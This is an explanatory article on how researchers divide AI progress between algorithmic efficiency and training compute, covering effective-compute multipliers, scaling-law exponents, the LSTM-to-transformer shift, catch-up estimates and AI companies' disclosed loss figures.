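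"Compute" in this table also covers more than better hardware, because a developer can get more of it by buying more of the same chips. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson's shorter post about the forecast, cites an estimate that the FLOP a dollar buys doubles every two and a half years, which is growth of about 32% a year. If that rate applied in the first column, better value for money would account for only 11% of the growth in effective compute, higher spending for 45%, and algorithms for 44%. A comparison of better programs with better chips would therefore use the 44% and the 11%.

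Some of the growth credited to algorithms may also depend on having more compute, because researchers use chips to test new algorithms. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses the same kind of algorithmic multiplier, but its model has a separate term for the compute used in experiments.

### When one multiplier is enough

Effective compute summarizes an algorithm in one number, *f*. This is legitimate if *f* is the same at every scale of compute and on every task, and if the old algorithm could match the new one's performance given enough compute.

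The scaling law shows what a constant *f* requires. Suppose the old and new algorithms have the same floor and the same *α*, and differ only in *A*. Setting their losses equal makes *C* cancel out:

*f* = (*A* of the old algorithm / *A* of the new one)^(1/*α*)

On a graph with logarithmic scales, the error above the floor then forms two parallel lines, and the horizontal distance between them represents *f*. If the two algorithms differ in *α*, the lines aren't parallel and the distance changes along the graph. Anyone reporting a tenfold gain would then have to say how much compute it applies to. Gundlach and colleagues found evidence that *α* differs between transformers and an older type of network.

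Constant gains can also be hard to combine. If one change doubles efficiency and another triples it, effective compute counts the pair as a sixfold gain. Gundlach and colleagues reversed four improvements to the transformer one at a time and multiplied the results, which predicted a combined gain of 3.55 times. When they reversed all four at once, the difference was only 1.33 times. They compare reversing a single improvement to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The car might run worse than the original Model T because the parts don't fit together, so the test would overstate the modern engine's importance.

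Many improvements help with some tasks and do little for others. In the estimates that Davidson and colleagues collected, extra training on carefully cleaned scientific text was equivalent to about 5 times the compute on general science and engineering tests, but more than 67 times on mathematics tests. OpenAI used examples and human preferences to train InstructGPT to follow instructions, which was equivalent to more than 3,900 times the compute at that task but brought no gain on many other language tests. Davidson and colleagues warn that a fivefold gain on one benchmark may be less useful than five times the compute, since a larger training run tends to improve performance on many kinds of task.

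Reinforcement learning is a clear case of progress on mathematics but not on prose. In this stage of training, which follows pretraining, a model attempts tasks such as mathematics problems, and training adjusts its weights to make successful approaches more likely. Kaplan (2026), the chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss doesn't depend on this stage.

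The choice of measure can change which of two models looks more advanced. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on the essay, gives Kaplan's figures for several OpenAI models. GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same text loss, 0.904 and 0.902, but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than either, 0.876, and scored 137. By loss, GPT-4.5 has the most effective compute of the three, while the index would give o3 the most. Researchers could agree to use the index, but its results depend on which tests it includes and how much weight each one gets.

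### Abilities the old algorithm never reaches

Sometimes no amount of compute would let the old algorithm catch up. For example, a simple neural network with one layer and two inputs outputs 1 if the weighted total of its inputs is above a threshold, and 0 otherwise. It can't learn exclusive-or, which outputs 1 when exactly one input is 1. Each input alone must push the total above the threshold, and the threshold can't be negative, because two zeros must produce a 0. Two ones then also push the total above the threshold, so the network outputs 1 when it should output 0. Longer training doesn't help, but adding a second layer solves the problem. In cases like this, *f* would have to be infinite, and Gundlach and colleagues treat the gain as undefined.

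Tools can give a model abilities that more training compute can't. A language model without access to the internet can't look up this morning's news, however much compute went into training it on older text.

For AGI, this may be the most disputed of the conditions. Davidson assumes that AGI could have been trained with the ideas of 2020, given enough compute and a few years for experts to experiment with it. Bio Anchors, the earlier forecast his model builds on, allowed that no amount of compute might be enough. People who think AGI needs a fundamentally new kind of algorithm will put a lot of weight on that possibility, and for them effective compute leaves out the most important step. It is less of a concern for people who expect current methods to keep improving as they scale.

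No experiment can directly test whether 2020 algorithms could produce AGI with enough compute. Davidson's median estimate of the compute required was 10^36 FLOP, about 300 billion times the largest training run in the report's calculations. Building AGI with newer algorithms wouldn't answer the question either, because nobody would know whether the older ones could have produced it.

### Training compute and inference compute

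The compute-equivalent gain counts only the compute used to train the model itself, so an algorithm can look efficient because it relies on compute used elsewhere. In distillation, a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the abilities of a larger model, BERT, with only 3% as much training compute. That is more than a 30-fold reduction, but it was possible only because BERT already existed, and the calculation leaves out the compute that trained BERT.

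Other methods use more compute every time the model runs. For instance, a model can write 100 solutions to a mathematics problem, and a verifier, which is a model trained to judge solutions, can pick the best. Davidson and colleagues estimate that this improved performance on one mathematics benchmark as much as increasing the training compute more than 26 times would have. Training the verifier added only about 0.05% to the original training compute, but each answer took about 200 times as much inference compute.

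Whether that is a good trade depends on how many answers people want. Suppose the original training took 10^24 FLOP and a normal answer takes 10^14. Training with 26 times the compute would use an extra 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, while the verifier method uses about 2 × 10^16 extra FLOP per answer. Ignoring the extra compute needed to run a larger model, the verifier method uses more compute in total after about 1.3 billion answers. A mathematician who needs one proof should use the verifier, but a company with hundreds of millions of users might do better to train a larger model.

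Reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering, make the same kind of trade. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to these models was worth about ten times the pretraining compute but required much more compute for inference. Test results therefore depend on how long the model may work. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes tests in which raising the limit on inference compute changed how capable AI agents appeared to be and how fast the best models seemed to be improving.

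Such methods count as software progress because they need little or no extra training compute, but using them takes more chips or more time. Faster chips for running models, like the one Taalas designed, would reduce the number of chips or the time needed without changing *f*.

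## How much of AI progress has come from algorithms and how much from compute?

Dividing the credit for AI progress requires estimates of how fast training compute and algorithmic efficiency have grown. Researchers can sometimes work out the growth in compute from what developers publish about their chips and data. They have to infer the growth in algorithmic efficiency from how well models perform, and their estimates range from less than twofold to about sixtyfold a year.

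### The first estimates

In 2020 Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, then at OpenAI, measured how little compute later networks needed to match the accuracy of AlexNet, an image recognition network from 2012. Gundlach and colleagues report in their review of earlier work that the compute needed fell by a factor of 44 by 2019. That is an improvement of about 1.7-fold a year.

The comparison is simple because it holds accuracy fixed at AlexNet's level, which later networks did reach. But that level was easy to reach by 2019, when the best networks were far more accurate. The 44-fold reduction in the compute needed to match AlexNet therefore doesn't show how much the same ideas helped those networks.

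The 2024 paper *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* fitted a scaling law to published results for language models from 2012 to 2023, allowing efficiency to improve with time. It found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, or fell roughly threefold a year. Over the whole period, efficiency improved about 22,000-fold. Physical compute still contributed more to progress, because the compute used in training runs grew even faster.

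Unlike the AlexNet comparison, this method has trouble separating the effects of compute and algorithms, because developers were buying more chips and finding better algorithms in the same years. Suppose every model from 2018 used about 10^20 FLOP, every model from 2022 used about 10^23, and the later ones were much better. The improvement could have come mostly from the extra compute or mostly from the new ideas, and the data would fit both explanations equally well. Only exceptions can separate them, such as a recent model trained with little compute or an old one trained with a great deal, and hardly anyone paid for an enormous training run with the methods of 2012.

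Developers also tend to save their largest training runs for methods that have already done well in small tests. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2025 note by Parker Whitfill, who argued that correcting for this link between compute and algorithmic quality could change the estimate by about a factor of ten.

### Joining many tests into one scale

The 2024 paper measured only pretraining, so it missed what models learn afterwards. Benchmarks capture that learning too, but each one is informative for only a few years. GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019, would score zero on a test that is hard for current models, which get nearly everything right on tests from 2019.

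Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, get around this by linking tests through the models that took more than one of them. If one model took an easy test and a medium one, and another took the medium test and a hard one, their results on the medium test connect all three. The researchers fitted a single formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks:

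score = σ(*a* × (*C* − *D*))

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* determines how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The S-shaped function σ converts any number into a score between 0 and 100%. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the difficulty, and if *a* is 4, it scores 88% when its capability is half a unit higher. On the resulting scale, GPT-4 is at 1.60 and GPT-5 is at 2.65, and the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year.

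The next step brings in compute, with a second formula:

*C* = *k* × ln(*F*) + *b*

*F* is training compute, *k* is how much capability extra compute adds, and *b* is the quality of the algorithms. Ho and colleagues estimated *k* from families of Meta's Llama models. Models in a family differ in size but share a training method and data, so *b* is the same for all of them and differences in capability should come from compute. The average *k* was 0.168.

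Given *k*, we can find *b* by subtracting compute's contribution from a model's capability. Among the most capable models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. For compute alone to produce that rise, ln(*F*) would have to grow by 0.297 / 0.168, or about 1.77, a year, which means *F* growing about sixfold. By this estimate, algorithms therefore improved about sixfold a year. The remaining 0.25 units or so of yearly progress correspond to compute growing about 4.5-fold, so algorithms contributed slightly more than compute.

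Using separate model families avoids much of the trouble with compute and algorithms rising together. But the three families give very different answers:

| Model family | *k* | Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 5-fold |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 4-fold |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 20-fold |

When *k* is low, extra compute adds little, so the formula attributes more of the observed progress to algorithms. The data include only four models from each family. Ho and colleagues could not explain why the newest family differed so much, and they trust it less than the others. With statistical error included, their estimates range from no improvement to 50-fold a year. They also had to assume that *k* stays the same when algorithms change.

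Part of the rise in *b* may come from inference compute. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best scores on an index built with this method began rising 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared. Those models use more inference compute, but the formula includes only training compute, so the whole gain counts as algorithmic progress.

### Catching up with an existing capability

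Some estimates are much higher because they measure catch-up progress. After a developer reaches a new level of capability, others later reach the same level with less compute, and the rate of catch-up progress is how fast that requirement falls. Frontier progress is measured by how much more compute last year's methods would have needed to match this year's best models.

Suppose a company reaches some level of capability with 10^26 FLOP, and a year later a competitor matches it with 10^25. Catch-up progress, the drop in compute needed to reach that level, was tenfold, and anyone with the two compute figures can calculate it. Calculating frontier progress would require training a very large model with outdated methods, so researchers have to extrapolate from smaller models.

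The two rates can differ a lot. A follower can train on the leader's outputs, as in distillation, and knows from the start that the goal is reachable, but neither advantage helps the leader go further. However, if extra compute improves the best models less and less, even a modest algorithmic improvement at the frontier could be equivalent to a huge increase in compute.

MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, estimates the first of these rates for models from 2023 to 2025 in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). The essay combines Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with scores on an index that averages ten benchmarks. For each score level, such as 20 or 25, it takes the models that reached that level with less compute than any before them and fits a line through them. By the median of these lines, the compute needed to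 reach a given score fell 16-fold a year. By a weighted average, it fell about 60-fold.

An early objection to *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* was that its result depended on two models, Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3. Both used so much compute for their capabilities that almost any later model would look efficient by comparison. The author reran the analysis without them and again got a median of 16-fold, with an average of 44-fold. The critic then withdrew the objection in the discussion under the article.

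The weighted average still depends heavily on one line. The line for a score of 45 covers less than seven months and implies a 30,000-fold fall a year, while most of the others imply between 8-fold and 26-fold. Without it, the average drops from 57-fold to about 25-fold. The median, 16-fold, hardly depends on that line, so it is the more reliable of the two headline figures.

Other objections apply to the median as well. Developers may have tuned newer models to do well on popular benchmarks, and test questions may have leaked into their training data. Newer models are also more likely to be reasoning models, which partly offset their savings in training compute by using more compute each time someone runs them. The author's overall guess for the following year was 20-fold, with a range from 2-fold to 200-fold. The critic, who had expected a lower rate, forecast a fall of about 13-fold at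 one score level, so their forecasts ended up fairly close.

### The best models and the cheapest ones

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied both kinds of progress together, using scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, for 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They attributed each score to the model's training compute, its release period, its developer and a remainder specific to the model. The effect of the release period represents algorithmic progress shared by all developers.

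Ten times as much compute would raise a model from 50% to about 69% on the test. Shared algorithmic progress over the whole period was equivalent to a 7.5-fold increase in compute. The first and last groups of models came out about 20 months apart on average, so the gain was roughly 3.4-fold a year, close to the 2024 estimate for pretraining.

Even so, Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of performance at the frontier to compute. The best model in their first period was Meta's Llama 2 70B, trained with about 8 × 10^23 FLOP. The best in their last period was GPT-4.5, for which they use a figure nearly 5,000 times as high. A 7.5-fold gain in efficiency is small by comparison.

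Efficiency mattered far more below the frontier. The least compute any major developer used to reach a low score on the test (15% after correcting for guessing) fell 50-fold, or almost 8,000-fold when small developers are included. People could therefore draw opposite conclusions from the same data, depending on whether they ask what improved the best models or what reduced the compute needed for adequate ones.

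The 5,000-fold increase is the least well-supported number in the analysis. OpenAI has not said how much compute GPT-4.5 took, so Mertens and colleagues relied on a website's estimate of about 4 × 10^27 FLOP. A commenter on the catch-up estimate uses about 2 × 10^26 FLOP instead. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* supports the lower figure. In it, Josh You of Epoch AI says that a run of 10^27 FLOP would need at least 200,000 chips, and that OpenAI had around 500,000 for all purposes at the start of 2025.

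Llama 2 is also a low starting point, because GPT-4 had already come out. Leaked figures quoted by Transformer suggest that GPT-4 was trained on about 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. If the chips averaged a third of their top speed, that is around 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The compute used for GPT-4.5 is unpublished, but estimates range from about 10 to 200 times that amount. With a 7.5-fold gain in efficiency, compute's share of the growth in effective compute would be 53% on the lower estimate and 72% on the higher one.

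Because the website's estimates were uncertain, Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis without them and found that compute was still the main source of progress at the frontier. They also left out reasoning models, for which they had no data on inference compute. With ten of these models added, progress at the frontier appeared less dependent on scale, but compute was still the main source.

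### What the companies have disclosed

For the models of 2025 and 2026, nobody outside the AI companies can reliably say how fast the compute used in the largest training runs is growing, because the companies rarely publish those figures. Until GPT-4, each major GPT release used roughly 100 times as much compute as the one before. GPT-5 broke the pattern by using less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5, according to Transformer. In You's judgement, companies might be able to afford a hundredfold increase every three years, which would mean growth of nearly fivefold a year.

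OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), by its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, gives a different kind of series, the log-perplexity (another name for pretraining loss) of the company's models since GPT-3.5. OpenAI measures it on part of its own code, which it keeps out of the training data. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to solve open problems in mathematics. If the company uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the probability a model typically gives to the correct next token rose from about 37% for GPT-3.5 to about 47% for the model at 0.76.

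Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the loss series. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026, then seven times as fast, by about 0.156 a year. A steeper fall could come from larger training runs, better algorithms or better data. OpenAI attributes most of it to long-term research and investment in compute, and a smaller part to AI's help with the work. But OpenAI didn't publish the compute behind each model, so nobody else can work out how much of the improvement came from compute and how much from algorithms.

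The shape of the curve is also in doubt. The blogger thezvi mentions in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Longer tokens leave more to predict in each one, so the loss per token can rise even if the model is no worse at predicting the text. If OpenAI didn't correct for this, the series understates progress around that time. Comparisons are safer when two companies share a tokenizer and a test set. For example, Microsoft got permission to use OpenAI's test set and reported 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model, which has the same tokenizer.

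By this measure, OpenAI's pretraining hardly improved from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and thezvi concludes that most of the company's progress in those years came from later stages of training and from the move to reasoning models. Anthropic's models followed a similar course for a while. According to IT之家, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index. Those gains can't have come from larger pretraining runs. Some of them might have come from more compute for reinforcement learning, but neither the loss nor the index measures how much.

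Kaplan published the Claude losses in December 2026 and gave algorithms more credit than OpenAI did. Kaplan thinks algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and Kaplan says public estimates have usually been too high. Kaplan still thinks compute may be the most important resource in AI research.

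The limit of 10^26 FLOP makes the claim about algorithms more plausible. If GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, most of the 2026 Claude models used less than five times as much, yet they are far more capable and came more than three years later. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) says the limit includes reinforcement learning and other training after pretraining, which rules out a large hidden increase in compute at that stage, at least for those models. Vladimir Nesov points out in a reply to the post that the very largest models may have used more, because the limit applies only to "most" models.

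Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, also credits algorithms with much of the recent improvement. But IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* reports him saying that the company believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, so its experience may not apply to the rest of the industry. Anthropic has not published the exact compute for each model. Kaplan's claim fits the published limit, but readers cannot use that limit to calculate how much of the improvement came from algorithms.

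The nonprofit METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has seen more of Anthropic's data than other outsiders. It estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as a year earlier. According to AP, METR could confidently rule out growth in training compute as the reason for the speed-up. This is better evidence about the cause of the speed-up than about how much of overall progress came from compute. If compute had grown fourfold in both years, it would have contributed to progress in each without causing any acceleration. METR also warned that the faster pace might hold only for well-specified tasks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers can't examine the reasoning closely.

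Kaplan's account and that of Mertens and colleagues describe different things, though they seem to conflict. The MMLU-Pro data end in March 2025 and leave out reasoning models, while Kaplan's evidence includes the models of 2026, most of which needed relatively little compute. Both accounts could be right if compute contributed more to progress until about 2024 and algorithms have contributed more since. Alternatively, compute may never have contributed so much more than algorithms, and the estimate for GPT-4.5 may have been too high.

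### Where training data belongs

All these estimates count training data as software, where it doesn't quite fit, because a better collection of mathematics textbooks isn't a better procedure for learning from them. Epoch AI counts filtering training data as a software innovation, alongside changes in a model's design. The company-specific advantages that Mertens and colleagues measured also include good data sets and access to larger models for training smaller ones.

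Unlike a published idea, better data costs money to obtain. AI companies pay experts to write examples and use compute to generate more with existing models. A company that copies a competitor's algorithm may still lack the data that made it work well.

Steven Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, separates data from the other things people call algorithmic progress. One group is changes to the learning procedure, such as the design of the network and the rule for adjusting weights. Apart from the transformer and one correction to the balance between model size and data, Byrnes thinks these changes have improved efficiency by less than a factor of 10 since 2018, or about 30% a year. Byrnes treats methods that let a model handle much longer texts as a separate group and does not estimate their effect.

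Engineers also tune programs to particular chips. Byrnes considers this work valuable but limited, since a chip can't be busy more than 100% of the time. Other changes give models new abilities, such as understanding images or using tools, and can't be measured well as gains in efficiency.

Tuning programs can lead to double counting. Suppose a company's chips do useful arithmetic at 60% of their top speed. The company buys many more chips, the links between them become a bottleneck, and the rate drops to 40%. Its engineers then restore it to 60% and might report a 1.5-fold improvement in software. But anyone who counts the new chips at 60% has already included that gain in the growth of compute, so multiplying that growth by the software improvement would count the gain twice.

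Byrnes suspects that similar double counting inflates a well-known estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Amodei guessed in 2025 that algorithmic and related improvements were raising efficiency about fourfold a year. Over seven years, that rate would compound to about 16,000-fold, which Byrnes cannot reconcile with the known improvements. But Amodei was guessing the current rate, and progress may have been slower in the past. Amodei also knows of work that Anthropic has never published, as Byrnes concedes, and Byrnes has no experience of training language models. Still, anyone who multiplies a company's own efficiency figure by its growth in compute risks double counting.

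Byrnes also tries the breakdown on a real case. Training GPT-2 in 2019 cost about $43,000. Nanochat, a small language model project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests and costs $73 to train, about 600 times less. Byrnes suggests this division:

| Source of the saving | Factor |
|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 |
| Better learning algorithms | 5 |
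| Programs better suited to the chips | 2.5 |
| Better training data | 8 |

The factors multiply to 600. Only the first comes from a measured trend, the roughly 30% yearly increase in FLOP per dollar. Byrnes chose the others to show that the account is plausible. Data is the largest factor in his estimate, but the choice of test favours it. The tests measure knowledge and reasoning, and nanochat trains on a carefully selected collection of educational pages, while GPT-2 trained on web pages that people had linked to on Reddit. The educational pages would probably help less on a test of predicting ordinary web text.

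## Is a better algorithm worth the same at every scale of compute?

Most estimates of algorithmic progress assume that an improvement saves the same fraction of compute in a small training run as in a large one. Gundlach and colleagues tested this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (November 2025, revised a year later). They trained and compared old and new kinds of language model to find out which inventions had produced the 22,000-fold gain in efficiency that Ho and colleagues estimated for 2012 to 2023.

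### Taking a transformer apart

The first experiment was an ablation study of a small transformer with 3.6 million weights. The researchers replaced one modern component at a time with an older one, retrained the model, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss.

Each component gave a gain of less than twofold. The largest gain, 1.87-fold, came from normalisation, which keeps the numbers passing through the network within a workable range. Modern transformers normalise before each layer's main calculation instead of after. AdamW, a newer rule for adjusting the weights during training, gave a 1.67-fold gain over the simplest rule. A better way of encoding each token's position in the text gave a 1.44-fold gain, and a new version of the simple rule that each layer applies to its results gave a 1.17-fold gain.

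Multiplying such figures together overstates the total here too. Including the gain from replacing the LSTM, an older type of network, gives a prediction that the modern transformer should be 21.7 times as efficient as the LSTM. When Gundlach and colleagues compared the two directly, the difference was 7.9-fold using lines fitted to many models and only 5.9-fold using individual training runs, so the size of the shortfall depends on the method. But for the four improvements that the researchers reversed together, individual runs gave 2.7-fold instead of 1.33-fold, which is much closer to the result of multiplication.

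Gundlach and colleagues then added published estimates for changes they could not easily test: about 3-fold for better data, 2-fold for a design called mixture of experts, and 1.6-fold for better tokenizers. These brought the total to about 76-fold, leaving a factor of 290 unexplained.

### From the LSTM to the transformer

An LSTM (long short-term memory network) processes a text one token at a time. After each token it updates a fixed-size list of numbers that serves as its memory. To continue "The keys that she left on the kitchen table" with "were" and not "was", the network has to store the information that "keys" is plural and keep it through every update until the verb.

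A transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, keeps the earlier tokens available. For each new token, it calculates how relevant every earlier one is and combines information from the most relevant. This step, called attention, lets the network use "keys" directly. But the number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length, so a text of 1,000 tokens needs about half a million comparisons and one of 2,000 tokens needs about two million.

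In their second experiment, Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers with 1.6 to 29 million weights and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million, using the same web text and tokenizer. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a loose target for the loss, and 29 times as much to reach a strict one. Epoch AI, using similar figures from the first version of the paper, puts the compute at these two targets at about 10^15 and 3 × 10^16 FLOP. So the transformer's advantage grew almost fourfold as compute grew about 30-fold.

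This wasn't true of the other improvements. Gundlach and colleagues also trained a "retro" transformer with the four older components, and its error fell almost as steeply as the modern version's.

### Why the gain grows

The scaling law explains how this can happen. Suppose that the error above the floor falls as *A* × *C*^(−0.05) with an old algorithm and as *B* × *C*^(−0.06) with a new one. If the old algorithm uses compute *C* and the new one reaches the same error with *C*/*f*, then:

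*A* × *C*^(−0.05) = *B* × (*C*/*f*)^(−0.06)

Solving for the compute-equivalent gain gives:

*f* = (*A*/*B*)^(1/0.06) × *C*^(0.01/0.06)

The first part is a constant, so *f* grows as *C*^(1/6). With 10,000 times more compute, the gain from the same idea is 4.6 times larger. If the idea cut the compute needed for a small run by half, it would cut the compute needed for the large one about 9-fold, without any improvement to the idea itself. If the exponents were equal, the power of *C* would be zero and the gain would be constant.

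Here *C* is the compute the old algorithm needs. A developer is more likely to start from the new model's compute budget. *f* grows as the fifth root of that budget, slightly faster than it grows with *C*, so the idea is worth 6.3 times as much when the budget is 10,000 times larger.

Gundlach and colleagues measured exponents of 0.067 for the LSTM, 0.089 for the retro transformer and 0.093 for the modern transformer. With those values, every tenfold increase in the modern transformer's compute makes its advantage over the LSTM about 2.4 times larger. The researchers treat the difference between the two transformers' exponents as negligible, but if it is real and continues at larger scales, it would double the modern version's advantage over the retro one between 10^15 and 10^22 FLOP.

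### Balancing model size and data

The other change whose value grows with scale is a correction to how developers split a training budget between model size and the amount of training text.

In 2020 a group led by Jared Kaplan recommended using most of any extra compute to make the model larger. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind found that this left models short of data, and they trained a model called Chinchilla to demonstrate a better balance. With ten times as much compute, Kaplan's rule calls for a model 5.4 times larger and 1.9 times as much text, while the Chinchilla rule calls for a model 2.8 times larger and 3.5 times as much text.

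The two rules agree at around 10^19 FLOP and diverge above it. By Gundlach and colleagues' formula, the correction yields almost no gain at 10^19 FLOP, a 3.7-fold gain at 1.3 × 10^22 and a roughly 46-fold gain at 10^25. These figures assume that the Chinchilla scaling law is correct and don't come from new training runs.

### Extending the lines to 2023

Gundlach and colleagues took 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP as the training budget for 2023 and extended their results to that scale:

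| Change | Gain | Share of the logarithmic gain |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| Rebalancing model size and data | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| Improvements with a constant gain | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| Total | 3,360-fold | 100% |

The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the gain. The total is 6.5 times smaller than the earlier estimate of 22,000. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that better data, many small innovations or errors in their exponents could explain the difference.

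On this account, much of what looked like a steady supply of new algorithms was two ideas becoming more valuable as developers bought more compute. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) calculates that without those two ideas, efficiency rose 2.6-fold over 11 years, or about 9% a year, while the earlier estimate for pretraining implies that it nearly tripled every year.

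Gundlach and colleagues estimate that algorithms may have improved only 20-fold at 10^16 FLOP, less than the 32-fold improvement they expect from ten years of Moore's Law. Someone training small models may therefore have gained more from better chips than from better algorithms, while the largest developers gained far more from algorithms.

### Progress compared with what?

When gains depend on scale, the measured rate of progress also depends on the algorithm chosen for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer who trains a larger mixture-of-experts transformer every year without changing its design. This design divides part of the network into many smaller networks and uses only a few of them for each token. The models' efficiency relative to an LSTM grows by about 63% a year, but they are always twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer, so progress measured against that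 baseline is zero. Both figures are correct, but neither measures whether anyone had a new idea.

Byrnes makes a similar point in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. Suppose the transformer's advantage over the LSTM was ten times larger at 2025's scale of compute than at 2018's. A standard estimate would show a tenfold improvement in algorithms over those years, even if everyone had used the 2018 transformer throughout.

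This makes it harder to divide the credit between software and hardware. Take the two algorithms with exponents of 0.05 and 0.06, and suppose the new one multiplies effective compute, measured by the old algorithm's standard, by 10 in a small run. With a budget 10,000 times larger, it multiplies effective compute by 63. Together, the new algorithm and the larger budget multiply effective compute by 630,000. If the algorithm changes first, it contributes a factor of 10 and the larger budget contributes 63,000. If the budget grows first, it contributes 10,000 and the algorithm contributes 63. The extra factor of 6.3 exists only because both changed, so any accounting rule that credits it to one of them is arbitrary.

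Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, illustrate the dependence with a deliberately extreme formula:

capability = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

In one model, capability equals training compute, *T*, multiplied by the smaller of *T* and the quality of the algorithm, *A*. If *T* is 10, improving *A* from 1 to 10 raises capability from 10 to 100. Improving *A* further, to 1,000, adds nothing until the developer gets more compute. In the usual model, which multiplies *A* by *T*, the better algorithm would help immediately.

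Cunningham and colleagues also suggest that the successful algorithms may favour large scales because researchers expected to have more compute and looked for algorithms suited to it. A company that will soon have ten times as many chips has little reason to perfect a method for small training runs. If budgets had stopped growing, researchers might have found more methods that make good use of small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. The experiments by Gundlach and colleagues can't rule this out, because they tested only existing algorithms.

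More compute can also make a good algorithm easier to recognise. Gundlach and colleagues note that a scale-dependent method may look unimpressive or even harmful in a small test, so a researcher with few chips could discard it. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, describes a hypothetical world in which nobody had discovered the transformer. With 2026 budgets, even a badly written transformer would beat an LSTM so clearly that nobody could miss it.

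### How reliable is the extrapolation?

The LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP, so the estimate for 2023 extrapolates from them by a factor of more than 100,000 in compute. A small error in an exponent makes a large difference over that range. Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the LSTM and transformer exponents by 25% in either direction. When they kept the losses at 10^16 FLOP as measured, the total gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. When they instead fixed the constant in the scaling law, which also changes the predictions for small models, the gain ranged from 17-fold to 2.16 million-fold. The two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the progress in every case.

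The paper's first version put the total at 6,930-fold, about twice the current figure, which is another sign of how uncertain the total is. The precise multiple deserves little confidence, but the widening gap between the LSTM and the transformer appeared directly in the measurements.

The LSTM may also have been at a disadvantage because it had only one layer, whereas transformers have many. A two-layer version did worse at every size Gundlach and colleagues tried, but two layers might still help in much larger networks. They acknowledge that researchers have spent years learning how to train large transformers and have published little about scaling LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the gap.

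*xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) gives this concern some support. The xLSTM, a modern descendant of the LSTM, reached a lower loss than transformers for the same training compute. This result makes it less likely that only a transformer could have improved so much on the LSTMs of the 2010s, though it doesn't change how much developers gained by replacing those LSTMs.

The transformer may also have been at a disadvantage because the models trained on passages of just 128 tokens, around 100 words, and attention is most useful in long texts. Longer passages might have produced a larger gap.

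Epoch AI's February 2026 article raises a different objection. AI capabilities had improved over the previous year although training compute grew little. A gain that appears only when compute grows doesn't explain that improvement well, and the article considers better data a more likely cause. Such a gain also doesn't explain Anthropic's 2026 models well, since most of them needed relatively little compute. If scale-dependent algorithms were responsible for those models, the algorithms must have been new.

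### A test with two sizes of model

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) had already divided algorithmic improvements into compute-independent ones, which help about equally at every scale, and compute-dependent ones, which provide most of their benefit only with a lot of compute.

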